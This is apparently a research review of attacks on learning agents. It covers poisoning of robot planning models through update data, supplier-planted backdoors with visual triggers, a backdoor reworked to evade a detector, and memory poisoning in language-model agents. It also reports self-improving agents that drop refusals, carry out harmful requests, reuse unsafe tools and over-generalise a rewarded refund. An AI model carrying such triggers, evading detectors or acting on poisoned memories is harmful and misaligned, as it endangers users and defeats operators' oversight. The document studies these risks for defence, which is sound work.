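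Other recent results assume a limit on the share of corrupted data or the number of corrupted labels. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) adapts Q-learning to corrupted rewards and finds an extra error proportional to the corrupted fraction. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this error, so if an attacker keeps falsifying 5% of the rewards, more data won't remove it. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) covers agents that learn from human judgements when an attacker flips some of them. Its main theorem requires a valid upper limit on the number of flips and assumes that the agent knows the transitions.

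### Learning from corrupted transitions

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the bandit problem relatively simple because it has no transitions to corrupt. In a planning model, a false transition can affect the agent's estimate of everything that follows.

For problems small enough to store in a table, *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives an algorithm with regret of order √T + C, where T is now the number of episodes. This matches the lower bound, and the algorithm doesn't need C as an input. It runs several learners, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and compares their performance. The next table shows why the form of the bound matters. It assumes T = 10,000 and a maximum reward of 1 per episode, so regret can't exceed 10,000 and any bound above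 that is uninformative. It leaves out all other factors, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

| Form of the regret bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² | 1,200 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| √T + C² | 200 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| √T + C^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 1,100 | 2,250 | 4,740 |
| √((1 + C)T) | 332 | 1,005 | 3,160 |
| √T + C | 110 | 200 | 1,100 |

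The first four forms come from earlier algorithms that also worked without being given the value of C. For linear models, Wei and colleagues achieved √T + C only with a method that takes too much computation to be practical, while their efficient method gives the fourth form.

Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, provide what they believe are the first such guarantees for an agent that learns an explicit planning model. Their agent fits its model to the recorded transitions, but divides the weight of each one by

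σ = max(1, U/α)

U measures how uncertain the model is about that state and action, given the data so far. The designers make α smaller if they expect more corruption. A false record does most damage where the agent has little other evidence, so the agent gives less weight to all records from those states and actions. It then keeps every model that fits the weighted data nearly as well as the best one. To encourage exploration, it plans with whichever of these models predicts the most reward.

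The regret is again of the order √T + C, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on C. For a linear problem with d features and H steps per episode, any algorithm has a regret of at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64 in some environment. With 10 steps, 11 features and C = 100, this minimum is 125, which equals the total reward from 125 perfect episodes.

When C is unknown, the designers must choose a tolerance. The guarantee holds only if the true corruption stays below it, and the bound includes the full tolerance even if nobody attacks. Ye and colleagues show that a tolerance of about √T barely worsens the bound. For 10,000 episodes, that tolerance is roughly 100 units, before factors for the complexity of the model.

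A budget of 100 units allows few large changes, because it counts the relative change in each outcome's probability. Raising the chance of a block from 10% to 90% on one trip uses 8 units, so the budget would cover only twelve such trips. If blocks normally occurred on 1% of trips, raising the chance to 90% would use 89 units per trip. The attacker also can't cause anything that was impossible before. These rules suit an attacker who slightly distorts common events better than one who stages rare ones.

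The weighting also hinders learning from genuine experience. A robot will give little weight to its first records of driving on ice because they are unfamiliar, whether they are genuine or false.

Some bounds appear to grow more slowly with C. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives one of the form U + √(UC), where U doesn't depend on the corruption. According to Wei and colleagues, an earlier bound of this form used a different definition of regret, and under their own definition it also has a term proportional to C. U can also be very large, because it contains the factor H²S⁴A, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For a small problem with 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, this factor is 64 million.

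### Why changing transitions freely is so much harder

All these guarantees depend on the attacker's budget being small compared with the number of episodes. An attacker who can choose every transition in every episode could make only one sequence of actions lead to a reward, and make the states along the way reveal nothing about progress. If an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, the learner would have about a million sequences to search, and each further step would double the number.

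*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) reviews proofs that regret must grow exponentially with the length of the episode in this setting. Most learning methods assume that a fixed policy visits each state with the same probability in every episode. An attacker who changes a single transition can make the same policy reach a state often in one episode and rarely in the next, so past results no longer show how good the policy is. Corrupted rewards do less harm because they leave these probabilities unchanged.

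A corruption budget doesn't help against an attacker who permanently controls one place. If an attacker blocks the same junction on every trip, C grows with each episode, and so does the bound on regret. Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore allow unlimited tampering at a fixed number of steps, Λ, but assume that no other transitions change. Their algorithm tracks what happens at the vulnerable steps separately, so it can still learn the stable part of the world from every episode.

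If the Λ vulnerable steps are consecutive, regret over K episodes is at most of the order √(H²K(SA)^(Λ+1)), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. This compares with √(K(SA)^H) when every transition is open to attack. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the factor multiplying K under the square root is 40,000 for one vulnerable step and about ten trillion when every step is vulnerable. To achieve the lower regret, the algorithm has to know which steps are vulnerable. Without that knowledge, the regret of a modified version grows with K^(2/3) rather than √K, which over a million episodes means 10,000 rather than 1,000 for the part that depends on K.

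An opponent in the same environment creates a similar difficulty. The result of the agent's action also depends on what the opponent does, so when the opponent changes its behaviour, the transitions change from the agent's point of view. Schlisselberg and colleagues describe how some researchers responded by setting an easier standard. These researchers treated the problem as a Markov game, in which all the players' actions determine the next state, and compared the learner's reward with the reward it could secure against the worst possible opponent. A learner can meet that standard and still do much worse than the best fixed policy would have done against the opponent it actually faced. Restricting the attacker to a few known steps probably isn't realistic for a cyber-defence agent either, since an intruder can act at almost any time and on many machines.

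### What the proofs do not cover in deep networks

The guarantee of Ye and colleagues requires that the true environment be among the agent's candidate models and that the set of candidates have a finite eluder dimension. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which, at each step, a model could closely fit all the earlier situations and still be wrong about the next. They bound it for tables and linear models, where it is at most about the number of features. They give no such bound for deep neural networks, which can fit the same data equally well and still disagree in other situations.

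The algorithm also has to search the whole set of plausible models, which Ye and colleagues concede is computationally inefficient for complicated model classes. They suggest estimating uncertainty from how much the predictions of several separately trained models differ, much as PETS does, but leave a practical version to future work. The proof wouldn't automatically apply to that version, because networks trained on the same corrupted data could make the same false prediction, and the agent would then give the corrupted records full weight. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* also leaves to later research both corrupted transitions and function approximation, which uses models such as neural networks in place of tables.

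Even where a proof applies, low regret doesn't guarantee safety. Regret is a sum of losses, so a bound proportional to the amount of corruption, C, allows many small delays or a few serious collisions. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* notes that the earlier corruption-robust guarantees it reviews don't address whether the learner satisfies its constraints. An operator also can't measure C from the agent's records, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the attacker.

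The theory of attacks has a similar gap. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue that earlier formulations of poisoning in reinforcement learning suit small problems and don't directly scale to deep planning models. There may also be no model close to the true one that would produce the harmful behaviour an attacker wants. Engineers therefore can't use the logarithmic bounds proved for bandits to work out how much false data would mislead a deep network. Researchers have had to find that out by experiment.

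## Can a neural planning model be poisoned through its updates?

In simulation, a neural planning model can be poisoned through its updates. Hu and colleagues altered up to a tenth of the transitions in an update to such a model, and the agent then earned less reward on all twelve tasks in their main test. The average loss ranged from 4% to 25%, and on two tasks random alterations reduced reward more than the planned ones. The supplier of a pretrained model can also plant harmful behaviour in it before the agent starts learning in operation, and later updates on clean data may not remove it.

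### An attack on the update data

The attack, called SWAAP, assumes that a developer trains a planning model on a large data set and then adapts it from time to time with transitions recorded by a deployed robot or another local device. The attacker can write to the local records, for example through a compromised logging program or as an insider, and may replace the recorded next state in up to 10% of the transitions. The attacker does not alter the starting state, the action, the reward, the model's parameters or the running agent.

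The target in most of the experiments was TD-MPC2, which in these experiments compared 512 sequences of three actions before each move. Its model was trained on a million clean transitions, then updated on 5,000 more. The attacker could alter 500 of the new transitions, or about one in 2,000 of all the transitions the model learned from.

The attacker looks for the altered data set D that solves

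minimise J(D) + λL(D)

J is the reward the agent earns in the real environment after the update on D, and L is the updated model's average squared error in predicting what happens there. The weight λ sets how much the attacker values keeping the model accurate. Without the second term, the attacker might choose a model whose predictions are obviously wrong.

Lambert and colleagues had already found a planning model that predicted accurately but performed poorly when used for control. They found it by adjusting the model's parameters directly, whereas a data-poisoning attacker can only alter the training data and has to rely on the developer's own training program to produce a similar model. Some harmful models may be impossible to produce with any permitted set of alterations.

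### How much reward the agents lost

The table gives the average return (total reward per episode) over ten runs. For "random alterations", Hu and colleagues aimed the same procedure at randomly distorted outcomes instead of a harmful model. For "harmful model installed", they left the data unaltered and replaced the agent's model directly, which SWAAP's attacker couldn't do.

| Simulated task | Clean model | Random alterations | SWAAP | Loss under SWAAP | Harmful model installed |
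|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 11% | 307 |
| Humanoid-run | 584 | 567 | 515 | 12% | 189 |
| Dog-walk | 798 | 794 | 748 | 6% | 523 |
| Dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 25% | 270 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 4% | 389 |
| Pen-twirl | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 22% | 2,743 |
| Reach | 743 | 664 | 606 | 18% | 410 |
| Push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 8% | 1,464 |
| Soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 14% | 1,555 |
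| Lift-cube | 193 | 178 | 175 | 9% | 136 |
| Pick-cube | 161 | 158 | 147 | 9% | 117 |
| Stack-cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 17% | 106 |

The median loss was about 11%. SWAAP did much more harm than random alteration on some tasks, such as soccer, where random alterations reduced the return by 13 points and SWAAP reduced it by 245. On lift-cube the two did about the same harm, and on push and stack-cube random alteration did more. On those three tasks the attacker gained little or nothing by first searching for a harmful model to aim at. The 22% loss on pen-twirl is also uncertain, because the return varied by several hundred points between runs even with a clean model.

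Prediction error was a poor guide to how much an update harmed the agent. On push, the updated model's relative error rose from 8% to 17%, and the agent lost 8% of its return. On dog-run, the error rose only from 5.2% to 6.4%, but the agent lost 25% of its return.

Installing the harmful model directly usually did much more damage than attacking through the data. On humanoid-walk, it cut the return to 307, compared with 775 through the data. The data attack therefore achieved only a small part of the harm the attacker had found to be possible, at least at this setting, which prioritized concealment over damage.

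### More altered data and more honest data

When Hu and colleagues put less emphasis on concealment in humanoid-walk, the same number of altered transitions cut the average return to 521. They also varied how many transitions the attacker altered and how many the update contained.

| Altered transitions | Transitions in the update | Share altered | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0% | 866 |
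| 50 | 5,000 | 1% | 844 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 5% | 739 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 10% | 521 |
| 1,500 | 5,000 | 30% | 242 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 5% | 540 |
| 500 | 25,000 | 2% | 679 |

The average was 521, with a standard deviation of 332 across episodes, so the humanoid probably walked almost normally in some episodes and failed early in others. An operator who watched a few good episodes could easily miss the problem.

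Adding honest data to make the update five times as large, while keeping the same 500 altered transitions, recovered less than half of the lost return. Altering 5% of the transitions also did more harm in the larger update (a return of 540) than in the smaller one (739), which suggests that the number of altered transitions mattered as well as their share. This comparison is rough because returns varied so much between episodes, but it fits the theory of corrupted learning, where many bounds depend on the total amount of corruption.

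The damage also depended on how far ahead the agent planned. When it compared 1,024 sequences of three actions, the agent earned 875 with the clean model and 656 with the poisoned one. With sequences of six actions, it earned 812 with the clean model and 87 with the poisoned one. A longer plan gives an error planted in the model more steps over which to grow. Planning further ahead made the agent far more dependent on the corrupted model here, although it normally helps an agent avoid delayed harm.

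### What the defences detected

The simplest defence in the study uses a trusted copy of the model from before the update. The defender compares each incoming transition with this model's prediction and rejects any that differ too much. But unaltered transitions differed from the predictions by about as much as altered ones. On dog-run, the average difference was 5.1% in the clean data and 5.2% in the poisoned data.

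A sequential detector should be more sensitive because it adds up small discrepancies over a whole trajectory. Hu and colleagues measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned trajectory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. On push, at the setting used for the main results, the detector's AUC was 0.509, and it flagged 8% of the poisoned trajectories and 6% of the clean ones.

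It did better against a cruder, less concealed version of the attack, with an AUC of 0.864. But at a threshold that flagged 6% of clean trajectories, it caught only 40% of the poisoned ones. On humanoid-walk, its AUC was 0.520 against the concealed attack and 0.665 against the cruder one, but this test used only ten poisoned and ten clean trajectories.

Trimming is a defence in which the training program repeatedly discards the transitions that differ most from the trusted model's predictions, in this case 20% of them, and learns from the rest. On humanoid-walk, trimming made the damage worse, reducing the average return from 521 to 183. When the attacker used a simpler method, trimming reduced the average return from 727 to 599.

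Hu and colleagues suspect that trimming removed honest transitions and kept the poisoned ones. But even if every discarded transition was honest, the poisoned share would rise only from 10% to 12.5%, and with a 20% share and no trimming the return was still 317. The discarded transitions may also have been the most useful for training, because an honest transition that differs greatly from the old model's prediction often contains something the model has yet to learn.

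A defender can also monitor prediction errors after the update. This might have exposed the poisoned model on push, where the error doubled, but by then the agent would already have been acting on the model.

### How realistic the attack is

The attacker in SWAAP has advantages that would be hard to get in practice. The attacker knows the model's design, parameters and training rule, and can collect data in an untampered copy of the environment. In the main experiments, the attacker also edits the compressed latent states directly. On a real robot, the attacker would probably have to alter camera images or sensor readings to produce the desired latent states.

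A preliminary test removed some of these advantages. The attacker prepared false observations using a model trained only on soccer, and the victim used a different model trained on many tasks. The victim's return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on push. Both drops were smaller than the standard deviation of the returns, so they are weak evidence that the attack works without exact knowledge of the victim.

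If the developer kept whole trajectories, a basic consistency check would catch the main version of the attack. The state that ends one transition also begins the next, so it is recorded twice, and the attacker changed only one of the two entries. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that changed both. With 5% of the transitions altered, it reduced the humanoid-walk return to 784, so the check makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. They also attacked DINO-WM, which plans from camera images. Its success rate at pushing a block to a target fell from 92% to 77% after an update in which 15% of the data were poisoned.

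The experiments were all run in simulation, and the attacker aimed only to lower the agent's reward. Making a robot take a particular dangerous action at a particular moment would be a different and possibly harder task. The defenders also used standard methods not adapted to this attack, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger detectors might succeed.

### Backdoors planted by the supplier

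An attacker who supplies the planning model can train a backdoor into it before publishing it, so the attack doesn't require the agent to keep learning. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built models that behaved normally until a magenta sphere appeared in the simulated scene. The agent then shifted toward an action the attacker had chosen in advance. Because the sphere was an object in the scene, the attacker didn't have to tamper with the camera images.

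Without the sphere, the agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal return, so they would probably pass an ordinary performance test. Huang and colleagues then showed the sphere for 16% of each episode. On two tasks with objects on a desk, the success rate fell by 90% for R2-Dreamer, a relative of DreamerV3, but by only 6% for TD-MPC2.

The difference seems to come from the agents' memory. R2-Dreamer keeps a running summary of everything it has observed in the episode, and the sphere still affected that summary after it left view. TD-MPC2 uses only a few recent images and mostly returned to normal once the sphere was out of view. But when the sphere stayed in view for a whole episode of another task, TD-MPC2 lost 99.8% of its return.

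Huang and colleagues adapted three existing backdoor defences to DreamerV3, and none of them removed the backdoor while preserving normal performance. The most successful defence pruned 15% of the units in part of the network and retrained it on clean data, which reduced the loss caused by the sphere from 50% to 28%.

In *TrojanWorld*, the attacker trains the backdoor against the same policy or planner that the victim will use. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker less control. The attacker publishes a planning model and then loses all access to it. The victim chooses the goal and, if the agent needs a policy, trains a new one on clean data. A policy trained this way for a simulated walker scored 961 normally and 42 when a coloured patch appeared in its camera images. The same patch made no difference to a policy trained with a clean model. In an agent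 that plans at every step, the patch cut the success rate on an arm-reaching task from 78% to 11%.

These effects ended when the patch disappeared, whereas those in *TrojanWorld* could continue, probably because Huang and colleagues trained their models to prolong the effect. Without that part of the training, DreamerV3 mostly stopped following the attacker's chosen action once the sphere was gone.

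Riaño and colleagues also compared four poisoned models with seven clean ones to see whether a buyer could recognise a poisoned model from its performance on clean data. Three of the poisoned models fell within the normal range on every measure, while the fourth clearly stood out. Poisoning also reduced a four-legged robot's return on clean data from 697 to 519, a drop that a buyer with a good reference model might notice.

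For agents that learn in operation, the most important result is that a backdoor can survive further training on clean data. After a moderate amount of such training, the walker's return was 952 without the patch that triggers the backdoor and 17 with it. Clean data contain no examples of the patch, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. A learning rate 30 times higher removed the backdoor but reduced the walker's normal return to about 670. An operator therefore can't rely on routine updates to remove a backdoor from an untrustworthy supplier's model. These rounds of retraining were short, however, and months of updates might have a different effect.

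One backdoor detector blended each incoming image with clean ones and checked whether the network's internal response stayed unusually constant. It identified the patch perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Riaño and colleagues then changed the backdoor to evade this detector, and its AUC fell to 0.49, no better than chance. A detector that does well against a fixed attack may therefore do poorly against an attacker who knows the operator is using it.

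Attackers can also exploit the way a policy learns from a planning model. Wang and colleagues describe BadDreamer, in which the attacker inserts a rider into driving videos but leaves the rider out of the recorded future, so the model learns to forecast an empty road even when a rider is visible. A second network, trained on correct actions, then proposed paths that did not avoid the rider, although the researchers never drove a vehicle along them. In another experiment, the attacker left the planning model intact but altered the images from which it generated experience, and a policy trained on that experience learned the backdoor. Restoring an earlier copy of the planning model would not repair that policy.

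### The untested cycle

SWAAP's test ends after one poisoned update, but an agent that learned in operation would keep updating its model. The poisoned model would change the agent's actions, which would determine the transitions it recorded next, and those transitions would enter another update. Wang and colleagues conclude that SWAAP demonstrates a compromised update but not a cycle in which the agent repeatedly poisons itself. They also list such cycles as untested for *TrojanWorld*. To demonstrate one, researchers would have to show, in a single system, that the attacked behaviour produces new data the system accepts, that this data enters a further update, and that the update affects later behaviour.

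The outcome is hard to predict. The agent will try a plan that the poisoned model overrates, and the next update may then correct the error. But the agent may not test a good action that the model underrates, such as the delivery robot's route A.

The nearest evidence is the test with larger updates, in which 500 altered transitions among 25,000 still cut the humanoid's return by about a fifth. But the unaltered transitions in that test came from an unpoisoned agent. A poisoned humanoid that kept falling would fill its records with falls, and none of the attack studies that Wang and colleagues review tests whether learning from those records would restore its walk or make it worse.

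## What happens when language-model agents learn from their own experience?

An agent built on a language model usually learns by writing notes about its work, while the model itself does not change. The program that runs the agent later adds some of these notes to the model's context, the text the model reads before it decides what to do. Agents have become better at their tasks this way, but in several experiments they also became less safe, even when nobody was attacking them.

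### Learning without changing the model

These agents don't usually have a separate planning model. The language model both predicts what an action would lead to and chooses the action, so a saved note can affect either. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the process with one formula:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the state, before task i, of everything about the agent that can change: the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the arrangement of steps the agent follows). τᵢ is the record of what the agent did in that task, rᵢ is the feedback on it, and f is the rule that uses them to update the agent. The feedback may be a user's rating or the agent's own assessment of its work. In most such agents, f changes only the memory, tools or workflow, not the language model.

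Suppose an agent that repairs software discovers that one project's tests fail unless it starts a database first. It could save the full record of the task, a one-line lesson or a script that starts the database. Shao and colleagues tested systems of each kind. AgentNet saves records of successes and failures and retrieves the relevant ones for a new task. SE-Agent condenses its past attempts into short strategies. Agents in the style of Alita write small programs during a task and keep them as tools. A lesson takes up less context than a full record and applies to more tasks, but it may omit the project it came from.

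The gains can be large. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, an agent that edited the program around its language model raised its success rate from 17% to 53% on a sample of real software bugs. The Chinese company MiniMax had its M2.7 model improve another model's coding performance over more than 100 rounds. In each round, M2.7 analysed failures, changed the code, tested the result and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax claims a 30% improvement on its internal tests, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. Because a process like this keeps whatever raises the score, it preserves safe behaviour only if safety is part of the score.

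### Agents that change their own weights

A few systems update the model itself. One is SEAL (self-adapting language models), which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced in June 2025. In SEAL, a model writes its own training data and then trains on it, as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) explains. For example, a model that has read a technical manual might write questions and answers about it. After training on them, it could answer similar questions without the manual in its context. If the model had misread the manual, the training data would contain the same mistake, so a method like this needs some test of the result.

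*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, describes a model that edits its own weights without training. The researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace for writing programs, and switched off all training tools. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it.

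In the eight sessions reported under the second of two test procedures, the model submitted three edits. The best raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another added 4.0 points, and the edit from the first session added 0.5 points, too little to rule out chance. Every session began with the original weights, so the gains can't be added together, and the 6.6-point gain is the best of eight attempts. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by late November 2026, and the preprint recommends that a person approve every model made this way.

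Language models can also edit one another. In a November 2026 blog post, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the small model had a known bug, and the models Astra repaired were thousands of times smaller than Astra. These results are about performance in mathematics and do not show whether a model stays safe when it changes itself.

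### How self-improvement can make an agent less safe

Shao and colleagues call such losses of safety misevolution. They looked for it separately in the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, using self-improvement methods that other researchers had designed to raise performance.

Experiments on changes to the model used systems such as Absolute-Zero, in which one model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. Every model that trained on self-generated data became less safe on standard tests, which include requests for harmful help, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When two models with 7 billion parameters trained for 200 steps, with a test after every ten, their share of safe responses declined gradually. One Absolute-Zero model gave safe responses 59.5% of the time after self-training, and an extra round of safety training raised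 this to only 62.75%, still below its original level.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising what it recently got wrong, changed more obviously. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites. This looks like catastrophic forgetting, presumably because the agent had practised completing tasks but not refusing them.

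The language model stayed frozen in the memory and workflow tests. The last column of the table shows the results with a written reminder added. In the memory tests, the reminder was to treat memories as references and decide independently. In the workflow tests, it was to pay attention to safety at the step that chooses the final answer.

| What the researchers measured | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with a reminder |
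|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: carried out harmful coding requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: repeated past successes against somebody's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: refused harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: carried out harmful coding requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The first two rows are results for SE-Agent running on a 480-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The agent spent three rounds repairing ordinary software and writing strategies for itself, then received requests for harmful programs with those strategies in its context. After learning, it neither refused nor fully complied in about a quarter of cases, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harmful code. The comparison also can't show whether the content of the strategies mattered or whether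 any long text about completing coding tasks would have had the same effect.

For the third row, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the history led the agent to reassure a gunshot victim and suggest deep breathing. Without the history, none of the seven language models behaved unsafely in these cases. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the 71.8% figure measures how strongly a misleading history can affect an agent, but not how often an agent would build up such a history by itself.

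In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent built its own memory, and researchers tested it with ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable, then suddenly became much less safe at conversation 60. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An operator watching for gradual drift would have had little warning.

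Generating several answers can partly explain the workflow result. AFlow tried 20 rounds of changes to the agent's workflow and kept the version that solved the most coding problems. That version generated three answers and picked one. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. The answers were probably not independent, since they came from the same model, but the calculation shows how a step that looks harmless can remove most refusals. The step also favored more detailed answers, which were sometimes more dangerous when the request was harmful.

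To test how agents reuse tools they have written, the researchers gave them two similar tasks in a row. The first was harmless, such as writing a tool to unpack an archive file. The second called for the same kind of tool but involved a security risk, such as an archive that might write files outside the chosen folder. Across eight language models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In roughly half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

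The tool test had 25 cases per model, so the gap between the best model (56%) and the worst (76%) is only five cases. The test also had no baseline from before the agents learned. An agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistakes, so the test shows that agents save and reuse unsafe tools, but not how much the reuse adds to the danger.

### Rewarding the wrong answers

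*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose memories contained a mixture of correct and misleading entries. The misleading entries were mostly accurate but left out a warning or made a single good outcome look like a general rule. For example, a note might record that coffee relieved someone's migraine but include no medical caution. One part of the test had 108 questions on topics such as health, money and privacy. The other had 83 workflow tasks, in which the agent used tools such as email and had examples of past work to follow, some of which were unsafe.

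Each case had three rounds of related requests, and the agent's own answer went into its memory after each round. In one version of the test, a second language model played a biased user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. The table gives the share of unsafe responses, averaged over nine language models.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 76% | 78% | 75% |
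| Questions, with biased feedback | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Workflow tasks | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| Workflow tasks, with biased feedback | 75% | 86% | 90% |

The unsafe share probably rose on workflow tasks because the later tasks were harder to do safely. Xie and colleagues also ran two of the models on these tasks without any memory, and the unsafe share was almost the same and rose just as much, from 78% to 89%. The growing memory and its misleading examples therefore seem to have made little difference.

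In the first round of questions, three of the models gave unsafe answers 79% of the time with memory and 40% without it. The gap narrowed to 21 and 24 points in the later rounds, so the harm came mainly from what the memory contained at the start. The best evidence that agents became less safe through use is the effect of the biased user, who by the third round had raised the rate of unsafe behavior by about 10 points on questions and 6 on workflow tasks. The effect was greater on GPT-5, which in the third round of questions gave unsafe answers 78% of the time with the biased user and 59% without.

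Telling agents to be critical of their memories reduced the share of unsafe answers to questions from 76% to 56% in the first round, but did little for workflow tasks. A tool that let agents correct their own memories generally worked better. With the biased user, it cut the share of unsafe answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the third round from 80% to 30%, though the agent could also check facts on the web in that test. The benefit depended on the kind of memory. With A-MEM, a system that organises memories more elaborately, agents with the correction tool behaved less safely on workflow tasks in most rounds than agents without it.

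In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues extended the misevolution tests, covering agents that learn unsafe shortcuts from memory and agents that create and reuse unsafe tools. Both problems persisted at levels they call non-negligible, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection. They also observed agents that took in posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that this might not make the agents less safe, at least over the period observed.

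All three studies found that misleading memories can produce unsafe behaviour and that written reminders only partly remedy it. The studies aren't fully independent, because several people worked on both the misevolution paper and the February report.

The percentages aren't comparable between studies either, because each defined unsafe behaviour differently. Shao and colleagues mostly used the judges that came with each safety test, many of them language models. For the 40 handwritten cases, they used both Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human judge. In the tool test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the models tested. It scored best, but by only one case.

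Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their judge and defined "unsafe" much more broadly, counting answers that played down a risk or sounded too confident as well as those that gave dangerous advice. This may partly explain why agents without memory already scored so badly. The researchers checked the judge against 50 answers they had labelled by hand and reported 96.2% agreement, although 48 matches out of 50 would be 96% and 49 would be 98%.

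### Who can write to the agent's memory

An attacker can poison an agent's memory without access to the model. AgentPoison (2024), the standard early example, placed false entries in an agent's long-term memory or in a collection of documents the agent consulted. The entries acted as a backdoor that made the agent misuse its tools, and the attack required no retraining.

AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can get a false entry into the agent's memory. Later studies consider people who can influence the memory through ordinary use. A customer can give misleading ratings. The owner of a web page can write text that the agent's search tool returns and the agent then saves. An attacker may also disguise a harmful procedure as a record of past success, which the agent is likely to consult again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that spread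 their content over several messages or hide it in files, where a monitor that reads only the conversation won't see it.

A false record affects a task only if the agent saves it, retrieves it and then follows it. If these happen with probabilities a, b and c, the chance that the record affects a given task is

a × b × c

Suppose the agent saves the attacker's text half the time, retrieves it in a fifth of its later tasks, and follows it in four out of five of those. The attacker then has an 8% chance of affecting the next task. But once the record is in memory, the agent has an 89% chance of retrieving it at least once in its next ten tasks. The false record can remain in memory until the agent meets a suitable task, whereas a false instruction in a single conversation would usually disappear when the conversation ended.

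Most published rates cover only part of this chain. Xie and colleagues placed the misleading entries in the memory themselves, so their 79% doesn't reflect how hard it is to get such entries saved. In such a test, an agent that was careful about what it saved would look no better than one that saved everything.

Shao and colleagues tested whether agents would turn malicious code into tools for their own use. They hid malicious code in eight popular public software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents running on six language models to build tools from them. The best model refused 27 samples (7.3%), and two models refused only one each. These agents had not been told to look for malicious code. When the researchers retested two of the models with instructions to assess each project and refuse it if it was unsafe, the refusal rate rose to about 69%. Much of the failure therefore came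 from not checking for malicious code, but even the agents told to check accepted nearly a third of the samples.

When an agent trains its model on its own records, poisoned data can also affect the model's weights. Liu and colleagues found that replacing 1% to 5% of a language model's training data with flawed examples could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. Hu and colleagues altered a larger share, 10%, in their main attack on a robot's planning model. The two results concern different kinds of harm, though, and a language model's dishonesty may be harder to notice than a robot's fall.

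### When harmless experience gains authority

Chen and colleagues argue in their October 2026 survey that an agent can become unsafe without taking in harmful content. Information that was harmless in one setting may become dangerous when the agent keeps it longer, applies it more widely or gives it more authority over its actions.

The customer-service agent's refund shows how this can happen. The agent first recorded, accurately, that it had paid a refund and that the customer had given it a high rating. This was a reasonable record to keep, because a colleague might later need to know about the payment. The agent then concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, but left out that this customer's demand was unreasonable. If the next customer asks only why a parcel is late, an agent that treats this lesson as a rule may offer a refund the customer didn't request. If the agent also builds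 the rule into a standard workflow, the company will pay refunds on the basis of one customer's rating.

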